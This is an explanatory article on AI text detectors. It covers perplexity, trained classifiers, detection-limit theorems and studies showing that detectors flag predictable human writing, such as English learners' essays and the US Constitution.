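# Do AI text detectors recognise machine authorship, or only generic writing?

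## How detectors work, and what the two sceptical claims predict

An AI text detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model, rather than a person, wrote a piece of text. Teachers run essays through detectors, and editors run submissions through them. Rising submissions have put pressure on editors. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, for example, received roughly 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and about twice as many by February 2023, when its editor closed the submission portal for a time, according to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026).

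Sceptics make two objections to AI text detectors. The first is that human and machine writing do not differ in any way a detector could find, so a verdict on authorship is little more than a guess. The second is that detectors respond to predictable, unoriginal prose, whoever wrote it. Critics often make both objections together, though in their strong forms they conflict. A detector that reliably picks out predictable prose does not give random verdicts, and if machines write more predictably than people do, it will also identify authorship better than chance.

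### Three kinds of detector

The simplest kind of detector takes an existing language model, called the reference model, and measures how well that model predicts the text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words before it. Perplexity summarises the probabilities of the words that actually occur. For a text of n words,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

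Suppose a model gave the words of a four-word string the probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. Their product is 1/32, and the string's perplexity is the fourth root of 32, or about 2.4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.4 equally likely words at each position. For a string with the probabilities 0.1, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 1/10,000 and the perplexity is 10. Low perplexity means predictable text, so a detector that uses this measure would flag the first string more readily than the second. Illinois State University's *Why Don't AI Detectors Work?* gives "I'd like a cup of water" as an example of a sentence with low perplexity. Replacing "water" with "spiders" makes the perplexity very high.

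The method works to the extent that machines choose likelier words than people do, and on average they do. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026), a benchmark of many detectors, found systematically lower perplexity in machine answers than in human ones. Using perplexity alone, a random machine text was scored as more likely to be machine-written than a random human one about 91 percent of the time.

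An ideal test would divide the probability that a machine produces a text by the probability that a person does. Smirnov (2026) points out in *Amplifying, Not Learning* that raw perplexity only approximates the numerator and omits the denominator, so it cannot distinguish text a machine is likely to write from text anyone is likely to write. Later statistical detectors are designed to address this weakness. DetectGPT makes small changes to a passage and checks whether the original sits at a local peak of probability, as machine text tends to. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars compare the text's probability with what the model predicts for text of that sort.

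Trained classifiers instead learn from examples. Developers collect many texts with known authors, label each one human or machine, and adjust a model until it sorts them correctly. The statistician Ambuj Tewari compares this to spam filtering (Tewari (2025), in *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good way…*). Baidya and colleagues trained five such classifiers by adding a two-option output to small pretrained language models and tuning them on tens of thousands of answers to questions, half by people and half by a chatbot. On new answers from the same collection, the classifiers rated a machine text as more likely to be machine-written than a human one at least 99.4 percent of the time. All five did worse on a different collection.

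A classifier will use any difference that helps it tell human text from machine text. Chatbots write longer answers than people, so a classifier could score well by learning only length. Baidya and colleagues guarded against this by pairing each human answer with a machine answer within 20 percent of its word count. Pairs that also match in topic and genre keep a classifier from relying on those differences too.

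The remaining kind of detector is a general language model that is asked whether a machine wrote a text. For years such models did badly at this. In the benchmark by Baidya and colleagues, prompted models did much worse than trained classifiers, but the models were small or old, and the best of them was GPT-4o-mini. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave the same instructions to 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. Each model had to list its evidence with quotations from the text, weigh it, and estimate the share of the prose that a machine wrote, from 0 to 1. An estimate of 0.5 or more counted as a machine verdict. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, was correct 55 percent of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2, from 2026, was correct 94 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50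 percent.

Watermarking differs from detection, which relies only on the text itself. Some developers can plant a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output and check for it later with a secret key. Tewari notes that this is verification and that it depends on the developer's cooperation.

### Error rates, thresholds and what a flag means

To turn a detector's scores into verdicts, somebody has to pick a threshold, the score above which a text counts as machine-written. For example, a detector might give five human texts the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.70, and five machine texts the scores 0.30, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. With the threshold at 0.5, it wrongly flags one of the five human texts, a false-positive rate of 20 percent, and correctly flags four of the five machine texts, a detection rate of 80 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduces the false-positive rate to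 zero, but also reduces the detection rate to 60 percent.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, an audit of four detectors, Jabarian and Imas (2025) treat the threshold as a policy choice because a school that fears false accusations should set it high, while a site that fears many fake reviews should set it low.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. The ten scores above make 25 pairs of one machine text and one human text, and the machine text scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 0.88. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. The 91 and 99.4 percent from Baidya and colleagues are AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.994.

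The probability that a flagged text came from a machine also depends on how common machine texts are, so none of these figures gives it. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) shows this with a detector that catches 95 percent of machine essays and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones. If 10,000 students hand in essays and 1 percent are machine-written, the detector flags 95 of the 100 machine essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 16 percent of its flags are right. If half the essays are machine-written, 95 percent of the same detector's flags are right.

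A teacher rarely knows which of these classrooms she has. A result such as "98% AI-generated" doesn't settle the question, because the percentage may be a rescaled score, an estimated share of suspicious sentences, or a probability that holds only for the mix of texts the detector's maker used to calibrate it.

### The claim that there is nothing to detect

The blogger Sean Goedecke states the first objection most clearly, in *AI detection tools cannot prove that text is AI-generated*. He calls the idea of "an intrinsic difference" between human and machine writing "just fundamentally mistaken". A language model learns to produce text as close as possible to its training text, which people wrote. The training text sets the model's voice, so a model trained on Shakespeare will sound like Shakespeare, and a thousand models trained on different collections would share no signature. A person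 could therefore have written anything a model writes.

The argument establishes that a detector cannot prove authorship, as its title says, but not that detectors fail. A person could have written almost any given paragraph, but detection depends on how often people write such paragraphs compared with how often machines do. The gap between the distributions of human and machine text, which statisticians measure as total variation distance, limits how accurate any detector can be. Goedecke accepts this. He calls detectors "impressive and useful", and suggests they work because the training that turns a raw model into a polite assistant pushes all the leading models towards a similar style, and most people who pass off machine text as their own use those models. On his view, a detector could be right nearly every time about text from ChatGPT and Claude but fail to detect text from a model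 that was trained differently.

Illinois State University went further, telling its teachers that, as of mid-2024, no detection service had identified machine text "at a rate better than random chance". The same guidance cites a study of submissions to a medical journal in which commercial detectors caught about 63 percent of machine text and wrongly flagged about 25 percent of human text. Those error rates are far too high to justify disciplining anyone, but the detectors did better than chance, since random guessing would flag human and machine text equally often.

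Such evidence supports the milder complaint that detectors make too many mistakes to justify a penalty. Indiana University's business school makes this complaint in a playbook for its staff, calling detectors "highly unreliable" (Tom's Guide's *A major university just banned AI detectors*). OpenAI similarly answers the question of whether detectors work with "In short, not in our experience" on its help page. The company released a detector in January 2023 and retired it six months later because of its low accuracy. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a computing conference, says it is "still contested" whether accurate verdicts on single texts are possible.

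### The claim that detectors flag dull writing

The Nigerian journalist Damilola Ayeni (2025) writes in *AI Writes. I Bleed* that "authorship, it turns out, is less important to the detectors than aliveness". On this view, detectors flag a lifeless human essay and pass a machine draft with some feeling worked into it. Ayeni's own trials do not fit the theory well. ZeroGPT, a free detector, rated Ayeni's best old essays 100 percent human, as the theory predicts, but it gave the same rating to the abstract and introduction of a research paper and to the clunkiest passages of Ayeni's early work. A few texts and one tool cannot settle the question, but a detector that measured aliveness should have flagged the research paper and the clunky passages.

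Smirnov makes a more careful version of the claim. He argues that a trained detector "does not learn an AI-versus-human boundary" but amplifies a measure of typicality that the model already had before it was trained to detect AI text. Typicality here means how predictable the text is in the model's internal representation. Detector makers concede part of this. GPTZero, for example, lists over-edited, generic prose and predictable vocabulary among the reasons a person's writing gets flagged.

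People whose schooling rewarded such prose have the most to lose. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, Marcus Olang' recalls the composition paper of Kenya's primary-school leaving examination. Pupils learned to open with a proverb, use impressive words from memorised lists, and finish by returning to the proverb. He writes that they were "trained to produce text with low perplexity and low burstiness". Burstiness is variation in sentence length and structure. His inference that detectors mistake such prose for machine writing is plausible, but the accusation he describes came from a human reader, who thought one of his proposals sounded like ChatGPT. Only a test can show whether detectors make the same mistake, and how often.

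Predictability carries information about authorship even if the second objection is right. The objection is that the signal, in Schnell's words, "may therefore be real without its cause being unique", because second-language writers, technical writers and careful stylists can produce predictable text for other reasons.

### What "unoriginal and boring" can mean

The complaint that detectors flag unoriginal and boring prose conflates three properties that must be measured in different ways. Perplexity measures how statistically predictable a text is to a reference model. Measuring how much a text reuses earlier phrases requires searching a large body of older text for the same wording. To find out whether a text is dull, researchers have to ask its readers.

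A text can have any of these properties without the others. In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane ran passages from her own 2019 book through a detector, which rated one as machine-written with 98.7 percent confidence. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that text from a language model's training data tends to be unusually predictable to that model. If that happened here, the passage was predictable because the model had been trained on it, however lively the writing was. The Kenyan proverbs were deliberately reused phrases, but the examiners who gave marks for them presumably did not find them dull. A page of random words has very high perplexity and almost no borrowed phrases, but readers would find it dull.

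"Generic" is a convenient word for writing that is predictable, repetitive or low in originality, whoever wrote it, as long as we state which measure we mean. If a detector flags low-perplexity essays written by people, that is evidence that it tracks predictability, but not yet that it tracks dullness.

### Four cells

Whether a person or a machine wrote a text is separate from whether the text is generic, so there are four possible combinations. The table shows what three hypothetical detectors would do with each.

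| Text | Authorship detector | Genericness detector | Useless detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and distinctive | passes it | passes it | flags a fixed share |
| Human and generic | passes it | flags it | flags the same share |
| Machine and generic | flags it | flags it | flags the same share |
| Machine and distinctive | flags it | passes it | flags the same share |

The claim that detection is no better than chance predicts the last column. An old open-source classifier in Jabarian and Imas's audit, trained on GPT-2 output, came close to this pattern. Even with the most favourable threshold for each genre, it flagged 31 percent of human Amazon reviews and 49 percent of the imitations that GPT-4.1 wrote. The commercial detectors in the same audit did not show this pattern, so the main question is which of the other two columns fits their results better.

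The predictions in those columns are the same for distinctive human writing and generic machine writing, and an ordinary benchmark may contain little else. Suppose 95 percent of its human texts are distinctive and 95 percent of its machine texts are generic. A detector that flagged all generic prose and nothing else would have a detection rate of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the same as the detector in Schnell's example, even though it had no sensitivity to authorship. High accuracy on such a benchmark therefore shows that a detector is not guessing, but not that it does more than flag generic prose. Only results on generic human writing and distinctive machine writing can show which column is right.

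Real detectors need not match any column exactly. One that flagged 1 percent of distinctive human texts, 15 percent of generic human texts, 80 percent of distinctive machine texts and 99 percent of generic machine texts would be responding mostly to authorship and partly to genericness. Comparing generic and distinctive texts by the same sort of author shows the effect of genericness, and comparing equally generic human and machine texts shows the effect of authorship.

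A detector that had learned Goedecke's house style, the habits of a few popular chatbots, would miss machine text written differently, as a genericness detector would. But it would also pass generic human prose that lacked those habits, which a genericness detector would flag. So when a detector misses distinctive machine text, we can't tell which kind it is without knowing how it treats generic human prose.

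A detector may also respond to a text's source or formatting, a possibility that neither objection mentions. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian, found that a text's source separated the human and machine classes better than its style did, and that changing the formatting but not the words could flip the verdict. If a benchmark's human texts came from one website and its machine texts from another, such a detector could sort them very well without recognising either authorship or genericness. A test therefore needs texts in both decisive cells, and those texts must resemble the rest in length, layout and origin.

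## A theorem that limits every detector, and what it leaves open

The objection that there is nothing to detect has a mathematical version. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves an upper limit on the performance of any detector, whether it is a statistical test, a trained classifier or a prompted language model. The limit depends only on how much the distributions of machine and human text differ. If they are nearly the same, even an ideal detector does little better than guessing. Most of the paper, like the 2025 journal version, concerns attacks that disguise machine text by paraphrasing it, but the theorem holds with or without an attacker.

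### The distance and the limit

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far two probability distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. If H(x) is the probability that a person writes the text x, and M(x) is the probability that a machine writes it, then

TV = ½ × Σ |M(x) − H(x)|

where the sum runs over every possible text. TV is 0 if people and machines write each text equally often, and 1 if they never write the same text.

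Suppose only four texts, A, B, C and D, were possible. People write them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a machine writes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The differences are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which add up to 0.8, and the TV is half of that, 0.4. A detector does best by flagging C and D, the texts that the machine writes more often. It then catches 70 percent of machine texts and wrongly flags 30 percent of human ones, a gap of 0.4, which equals the TV. If it flagged only D, it would catch 40 percent and wrongly flag 10 percent, a gap of 0.3.

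The same reasoning works for any number of texts. A detector with a fixed threshold divides all possible texts into those it flags and those it passes. Its detection rate is the total machine probability of the flagged texts, and its false-positive rate is their total human probability. The gap between the rates is therefore the sum of M(x) − H(x) over the flagged texts. This sum is largest when the detector flags exactly those texts for which M(x) is greater than H(x). Because each distribution adds up to 1, the positive differences make up half of the total, so the largest possible sum is the TV:

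detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV

The limit on AUROC follows from a drawing. Plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold, inside a square with sides of length 1. AUROC is the area under the curve. At a false-positive rate of f, the curve can be no higher than f + TV, and it can never be higher than 1. This rules out a triangle in the top left corner of the square, with two sides of length 1 − TV and an area of (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting the triangle from the square gives

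AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2

The table shows the result for three distances. The last column assumes equal numbers of human and machine texts. Schnell explains that the smallest possible share of wrong verdicts is then ½(1 − TV).

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate | Smallest share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.995 | 91% | 5% |
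| 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595 | 11% | 45% |

When the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.9, the highest possible AUROC is 0.995, yet a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human texts still misses at least 9 percent of machine texts. A school can catch 90 percent of machine essays at the same false-positive rate only if the TV is at least 0.89.

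Even the best detector may not reach the ceiling on AUROC. A detector built from the exact distributions of both kinds of text would achieve the full gap at one threshold, but not necessarily at the others. With a TV of 0.5, its AUROC could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.875.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who developed a well-known watermark, objected that the true TV is always close to 1. A language model chooses its words using a pseudorandom number generator, which calculates its numbers from a short starting value called the seed. With a given generator, the model can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of all possible texts, and a person would almost never write one of those. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that no practical detector could exploit this, because it would have to work out the seed. They proved that the original limit still holds, with a negligible correction, for any detector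 that runs in a reasonable time.

### Whether machine text converges on human text

The theorem does not determine the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text, so it does not imply that detection is hard. To reach that conclusion, Sadasivan and colleagues also assume that as more advanced models imitate human text, their output gets closer to it. They call this assumption the core of their argument, but acknowledge that it is very difficult to check because nobody can estimate the probability of every possible text from a finite sample.

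They offer two small experiments in support. The first used an artificial language with texts three words long, for which they could calculate the TV exactly. They trained simple neural networks of several sizes on 20,000 samples, and the larger networks came closer to the source. The second compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. They sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced every word with its group, and measured how often each sequence of groups occurred. Again the larger models came closer to the web text. But replacing words with groups discards nearly everything a detector would use. It can only shrink the distance or leave it unchanged, so the original texts may have remained far apart.

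Both experiments also used models trained only to imitate human writing. Developers train ChatGPT and its rivals further by rewarding answers written in a chosen manner. A better assistant need not imitate the average writer more closely, and for some purposes it should not. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that helps people with moderate English write better. If the model succeeds, its text differs from theirs, and that difference makes it detectable.

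Researchers can isolate the effect of assistant training by comparing an assistant with its base model, the version that has only learned to continue text. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave both versions of Llama-3-8B the opening sentences of 256 human passages and ran the continuations through two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram. On average, GPTZero gave the base model's text a 96.7 percent probability of being human and the assistant's text 30.3 percent. Pangram gave them 98.8 and 17.1 percent. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that when assistants and their base models continued the same human-written openings, the assistants' text resembled a large collection of existing writing less, and detectors flagged it more often.

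The premise fits base models better than assistants. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026) found that Pangram generally flagged text from larger base models less often than text from smaller ones. For an assistant, better imitation reduces the total variation distance but assistant training increases it, and the theorem does not determine which effect is stronger.

Base-model text that evades commercial detectors may still differ noticeably from human text. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes a detector trained partly on base-model text. It correctly classified 97.33 percent of the new texts in the base-model test, although the whole collection contained only 600 texts. The commercial detectors may have learned mainly the assistant house style that Goedecke describes.

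Models can write much more like humans when trained to do so. *When Detection Fails* (2025) studied imitations of social media posts, using a classifier trained on the same kind of text it had to judge. The classifier recognised all the text from ordinary models that were given no human examples. When the researchers trained GPT-4o further to imitate real posts, the classifier's accuracy fell by nearly 30 percentage points. The convergence that Sadasivan and colleagues assume is therefore possible, but it does not follow automatically from better assistants.

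### Error rates give a minimum distance

Because the gap between a detector's two rates cannot exceed the TV, any gap that a detector achieves is a lower bound on the TV. In the medical-journal study that Illinois State University cites, the gap was about 38 percentage points, so the TV between the study's human and machine texts was at least about 0.38. For the wholly human and wholly machine-written texts that Desai and colleagues tested, it was at least about 0.97.

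Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, states the rule in terms of accuracy. If human and machine texts are equally common and a classifier has accuracy *a*, the TV is at least 2*a* − 1. An accuracy of 90 percent implies a TV of at least 0.8.

A poor result does not set a maximum on how much the two distributions differ. When a detector is right half the time, the distributions may be identical, or the detector may be bad. Many failed detectors therefore cannot establish the first objection, but one successful detector can refute it for the texts in the test.

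The refutation applies only to those texts, because total variation distance (TV) covers every difference between two collections, including differences in source or formatting. A different mix of writers, models or genres would also have a different TV.

### Small differences add up

Chakraborty and colleagues accept the theorem but reject the pessimistic conclusion, because the total variation distance between human and machine text depends on how much text the detector sees at once. A hundred human sentences are easy to tell from a hundred machine sentences, even if a single human sentence may be hard to tell from a single machine one.

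Suppose a detector judges a single sentence correctly 60 percent of the time, whether a person or a machine wrote it. It catches 60 percent of machine sentences but also wrongly flags 40 percent of human ones, so a single judgement is useless for accusing anyone. If the detector instead judges 101 independent sentences by the same author and goes with the majority, it needs at least 51 correct judgements. It makes 60.6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

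For sentences with a TV of δ, Chakraborty and colleagues proved that the number of independent sentences a detector needs to reach an AUROC of a is of the order

(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − a))

Halving the distance quadruples the amount of text, but any distance above zero is enough if the text is long enough.

Their experiments show the trend the theory predicts. Older detectors improved from an AUROC of around 0.5 to around 0.9 as the passages grew longer. The estimated AUROC of the best possible detector also rose, from 0.58 using single words to 0.97 using six-word phrases. That second increase is weaker evidence, because two small collections of text share few six-word phrases even if people wrote both.

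The theory is weak where it assumes that samples are independent, because sentences in an essay share a writer, a topic and a register. If a detector misjudges the opening because the writer is formal, it will probably misjudge the next paragraph for the same reason. In the extreme case that all 101 judgements are right or wrong together, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time. If the 101 sentences carried as much evidence as 11 independent ones, it would be right about 75 percent of the time. Sadasivan and colleagues raise this objection, and add that a teacher cannot reasonably ask a student to write several essays for one assignment just to give a detector more samples.

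Chakraborty and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem with a second theorem, which divides a text into independent passages, each containing linked sentences. The stronger the links and the longer the passages, the more text a detector needs. This works if a long text contains many separate passages. If one style runs strongly through the whole text, each additional sentence gives the detector more text but also increases the amount it needs.

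Other researchers have tried to measure or avoid this difficulty. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) accounts for the dependence between tokens (words or pieces of words) by treating a text as shorter than it is. It calculates that a detector using one simple score would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80 percent of machine texts while wrongly flagging 5 percent of human ones. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) proves that both kinds of error can fall exponentially with text length even when words depend on one another. But its detection test applies to a language model that the tester can name in advance, and the alternative author must be distinguishable from that model.

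A detector needs even more text when some passages in the machine's output are human-like. It needs about four times as much if half of the output is human-like, according to the bound in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025).

Schnell sees no contradiction between the two theorems, because Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as the distributions approach each other, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much evidence a remaining difference can yield. Extra text never makes the best possible detector worse, but without further assumptions its error is not guaranteed to fall to zero.

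### Writers the assessor does not know

Longer texts can make false flags more likely for a person whose writing habits resemble a machine's. Suppose the detector in the example wrongly flags 40 percent of human sentences on average, but 60 percent of the sentences of one student who writes very formally. If those judgements were independent, the majority vote would wrongly flag about 98 percent of her 101-sentence essays. The calculation by Chakraborty and colleagues avoids this outcome by treating each human sentence as a new draw from the same human distribution, so that personal habits average out, which they don't do within a single student's essay.

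Sadasivan and colleagues compare machine text with one known human distribution. Garland argues separately that each student has her own distribution, which the assessor usually doesn't know, and that some students might write much as language models do even if the models stopped improving today.

Suppose that a share s of students have personal distributions within a distance d of the machine's. For each of these students, the inequality gives a false-positive rate of at least the detection rate minus d. Even if the detector never wrongly flags anyone else, it follows that

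average false-positive rate ≥ s × (detection rate − d)

Garland illustrates the formula with a detector that catches 80 percent of machine essays, at a university where 10 percent of students' writing is within a distance of 0.05 of the machine's. The average false-positive rate is then at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 7.5 percent. If 10,000 students each hand in one essay of their own, the detector would wrongly flag at least 750 of them on average.

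The university could instead promise that no student will face a false-positive rate above 1 percent. If the student whose writing is closest to the machine's is at a distance of 0.05, the detector can then catch at most 6 percent of machine essays. Better engineering cannot remove this trade-off, because the inequality holds for every detector that uses only one text and no other information about the student.

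The 750 false accusations and the 6 percent are illustrations, calculated from inputs that Garland chose to produce error rates of roughly the size earlier studies had reported. Garland states that the true values are unknown. The figures are therefore not independent evidence that detectors fail at real universities. If every student's writing were at a distance of 0.9 from the machine's, the formula would allow this detector a false-positive rate of zero.

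Garland's argument that the inputs are plausible is not convincing. Part of it relies on the high false-positive rates of older detectors on essays by second-language writers, but a poor detector may flag essays that a better one would pass. Garland also infers that individual students' writing is close to machine writing because human writing as a whole is. A remark in the paper's appendix shows that this does not follow. If one student always writes formally, another never does, and a machine writes each way half the time, the students' pooled writing could match the machine's exactly, with a TV of 0, while each student's writing remained at a distance of at least 0.5 from the machine's.

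The formula is more useful when a university has real error rates. If a detector caught 80 percent of machine essays and wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of the students' own, at most 0.7 percent of the students could be within 0.05 of the machine. An average for the whole university could still hide a badly affected group. Garland therefore recommends testing detectors on essays that students are known to have written themselves, and reporting results separately for each group of students and each type of assignment. The type of assignment matters because people and machines have less room to differ in a 500-word summary of a set article than in a personal reflection.

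### What remains to measure

The strong form of the first objection amounts to claiming that the TV is zero. None of these theorems proves that, and a detector with a real gap between its two rates disproves it for the texts tested. The mathematics does support Goedecke's narrower point that a detector cannot prove authorship.

The second objection still applies even when the TV is large, because TV includes differences in predictability along with all the others. Baidya and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.91 from perplexity alone, which is possible only if the TV is at least 0.57. So the TV can be large simply because machines write more predictably. No theorem gives the distance between human and machine texts that are equally predictable, so researchers have to measure it.

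## Essays by non-native English writers flagged as machine-written

The original evidence for the second objection is an experiment on essays by learners of English. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors available online in March 2023: Originality.AI, Quill.org, Sapling, Crossplag, GPTZero, ZeroGPT and OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 text.

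The study compared 91 essays written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, with 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are 13 or 14 years old. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and dated from 2020 or earlier. The eighth-graders' essays came from a collection released in 2012. All the essays predate ChatGPT, so every flag was a false positive.

On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2 percent of the TOEFL essays and 5.2 percent of the American ones. Rates ranged across detectors from 48 to 76 percent for the learners and from 0 to 12 percent for the native speakers, according to Pastis (2023), in *‘Don’t use AI detectors for anything important’*. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one, so a teacher who kept trying detectors until one gave a positive result would have accused nearly all of these writers.

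### Why a small vocabulary looks machine-written

Learners of English know fewer words than fluent writers, so they choose common ones more often. A fluent writer might write "a festering problem" where a learner is likely to write "a big problem", and a language model assigns "big" a much higher probability than "festering".

A few such choices can change a detector's verdict. Suppose a 100-word essay has a perplexity of 25, and the writer replaces ten of its words with words to which the model assigns ten times the probability. If the other 90 probabilities stay the same, the product of the probabilities grows by a factor of 10¹⁰. Perplexity is divided by the hundredth root of that factor, about 1.26, and falls to about 20. A detector that flags everything below 22 would pass the first version and flag the second.

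Grammatical mistakes, by contrast, make an essay less predictable, because a model gives them low probability. Whether a learner's essay is more predictable than a native speaker's therefore depends on which effect is larger. In the TOEFL set, the 18 essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. Liang and colleagues also compared the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference with a submission deadline before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even among papers with similar reviewer ratings.

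A direct test of the explanation used ChatGPT to change the vocabulary of the essays. When ChatGPT made the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the average share flagged fell from 61.2 to 11.8 percent, and only one essay was still flagged by all seven detectors. When it simplified the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the share rose from 5.2 to 56.7 percent. Perplexity rose in the TOEFL essays and fell in the American ones.

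The TOEFL result is stronger evidence than the American one that the detectors respond to generic writing rather than machine authorship. ChatGPT had edited the simplified American essays, so a detector that flagged them may have been detecting its edits. But ChatGPT had also edited the enriched TOEFL essays, and the detectors flagged those much less often than the untouched originals. A detector of machine authorship should have flagged the edited essays more often.

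Wording also affected whether detectors caught machine-written text. ChatGPT wrote 31 college admission essays, and at least one detector caught all of them. After ChatGPT rewrote them in "literary language", no detector caught more than 13 percent. For scientific abstracts, asking for "advanced technical language" reduced the highest detection rate from 68 to 28 percent. Perplexity rose in both cases.

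Janelle Shane, the blogger whose book a detector had flagged, used the literary prompt to have ChatGPT rewrite a passage from it. Pastis reports that one detector called Shane's original "very likely to be AI-written". The sentence rated most human listed the ingredients of a sandwich as "jam, ice cubes, and old socks". ChatGPT's version, which included the words "forsaken hosiery", was rated "likely written entirely by human".

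The essays in the main study fill all four combinations of author and predictability:

| Text | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Human, less predictable (American essays) | 5% on average |
| Human, more predictable (TOEFL essays) | 61% on average |
| Machine, more predictable (first drafts of admission essays) | up to 100% |
| Machine, less predictable (the same essays in literary language) | up to 13% |

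This is close to what a detector that responded only to generic writing would produce, if low perplexity measures how generic a text is. The match is not exact, and the texts differ in more than predictability. The Chinese TOEFL candidates and American 13-year-olds differed in age and wrote for different examiners, so first language may not explain the whole gap between 61 and 5 percent. The rewriting experiment is less affected by this problem because it compares each essay with a rewritten version of itself.

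Liang and colleagues note that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, already an old model in 2023. They did not test DetectGPT, which was too slow for wide use. Their results are strong evidence about seven products in one month of 2023, but may not hold for other detectors.

### A text that models have nearly memorised

Detectors have also flagged text by writers with large vocabularies, including the Constitution of the United States. The best-documented case is in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the Binoculars detector. Its developers ran it on 11 famous texts, and the Constitution scored as the most machine-like.

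Binoculars uses two closely related language models. It takes the logarithm of a text's perplexity according to the first model and divides it by a similar measure of how unlikely the second model's predictions at the same points are according to the first. The division is meant to adjust for subjects that make text hard for any model to predict. The developers give the example of a capybara who is an astrophysicist, a subject that leads to unusual sentences even when a machine writes them. Binoculars flags a text as machine-written if the ratio is below 0.901.

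For the Constitution, the two logarithms were 0.668 and 0.879, which gives a ratio of 0.76. The first figure corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.95, compared with about 15 for the first chapter of *A Tale of Two Cities*. Binoculars also flagged Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech and a passage from the *Cosmos* series, but not the other eight texts.

The Constitution is so predictable because language models have nearly memorised it from the many copies in their training data. Hans and colleagues compared two Bob Dylan songs and found a perplexity of about 3 for "Blowin' in the Wind" and about 27 for an unreleased song. The famous song's refrain accounts for some of the difference, but the main reason is probably that the song appeared far more often in the model's training data, and perplexity doesn't measure how dull a listener would find either song.

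For someone building a detector, flagging the Constitution is not entirely a malfunction, because a language model is likely to produce that text if asked for it. The developers suggest that such flags could help find plagiarism. It is a mistake, however, to read them as statements about who first wrote the text.

The flag on the Constitution is therefore evidence that Binoculars responds to predictability, but not that it would flag a plain school essay, because no model has memorised an essay that a student has just written. Not all detectors share this fault. In 2026, an anonymous commenter on Hacker News reported that Pangram rated the Constitution as 100 percent human-written, which would not be surprising from a classifier trained on labelled human examples.

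### Retests from 2024 onward

Hans and colleagues also tested Binoculars on essays from EssayForum, a website where learners of English ask for help with academic writing. They used both the original essays and versions with corrected grammar, and Binoculars wrongly flagged 0.33 percent of each as machine-written.

The detection rate of Binoculars was less consistent. It detected about 90 percent of the GPT-4 texts in one collection of machine answers, but only 54 of 129 (42 percent) in a smaller sample from the same source. It clearly did not classify everything as human, but whatever made it less likely to flag learners' essays may also have made it miss more machine-written text.

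Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools and universities, responded to the 2023 study with its own figures. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the company reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. This is plausible because a short text gives any detector less evidence, but Turnitin has a commercial interest in the result.

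A detector built for one kind of essay can be very accurate. Yang Jiang, a researcher at ETS, which runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, describes classifiers that identified ChatGPT's GRE essays with close to 100 percent accuracy. Wrongly flagging 61 percent of English learners' essays, as happened in 2023, would probably lower that figure noticeably. If half the essays were human-written and learners had written a third of those, that error alone would reduce accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

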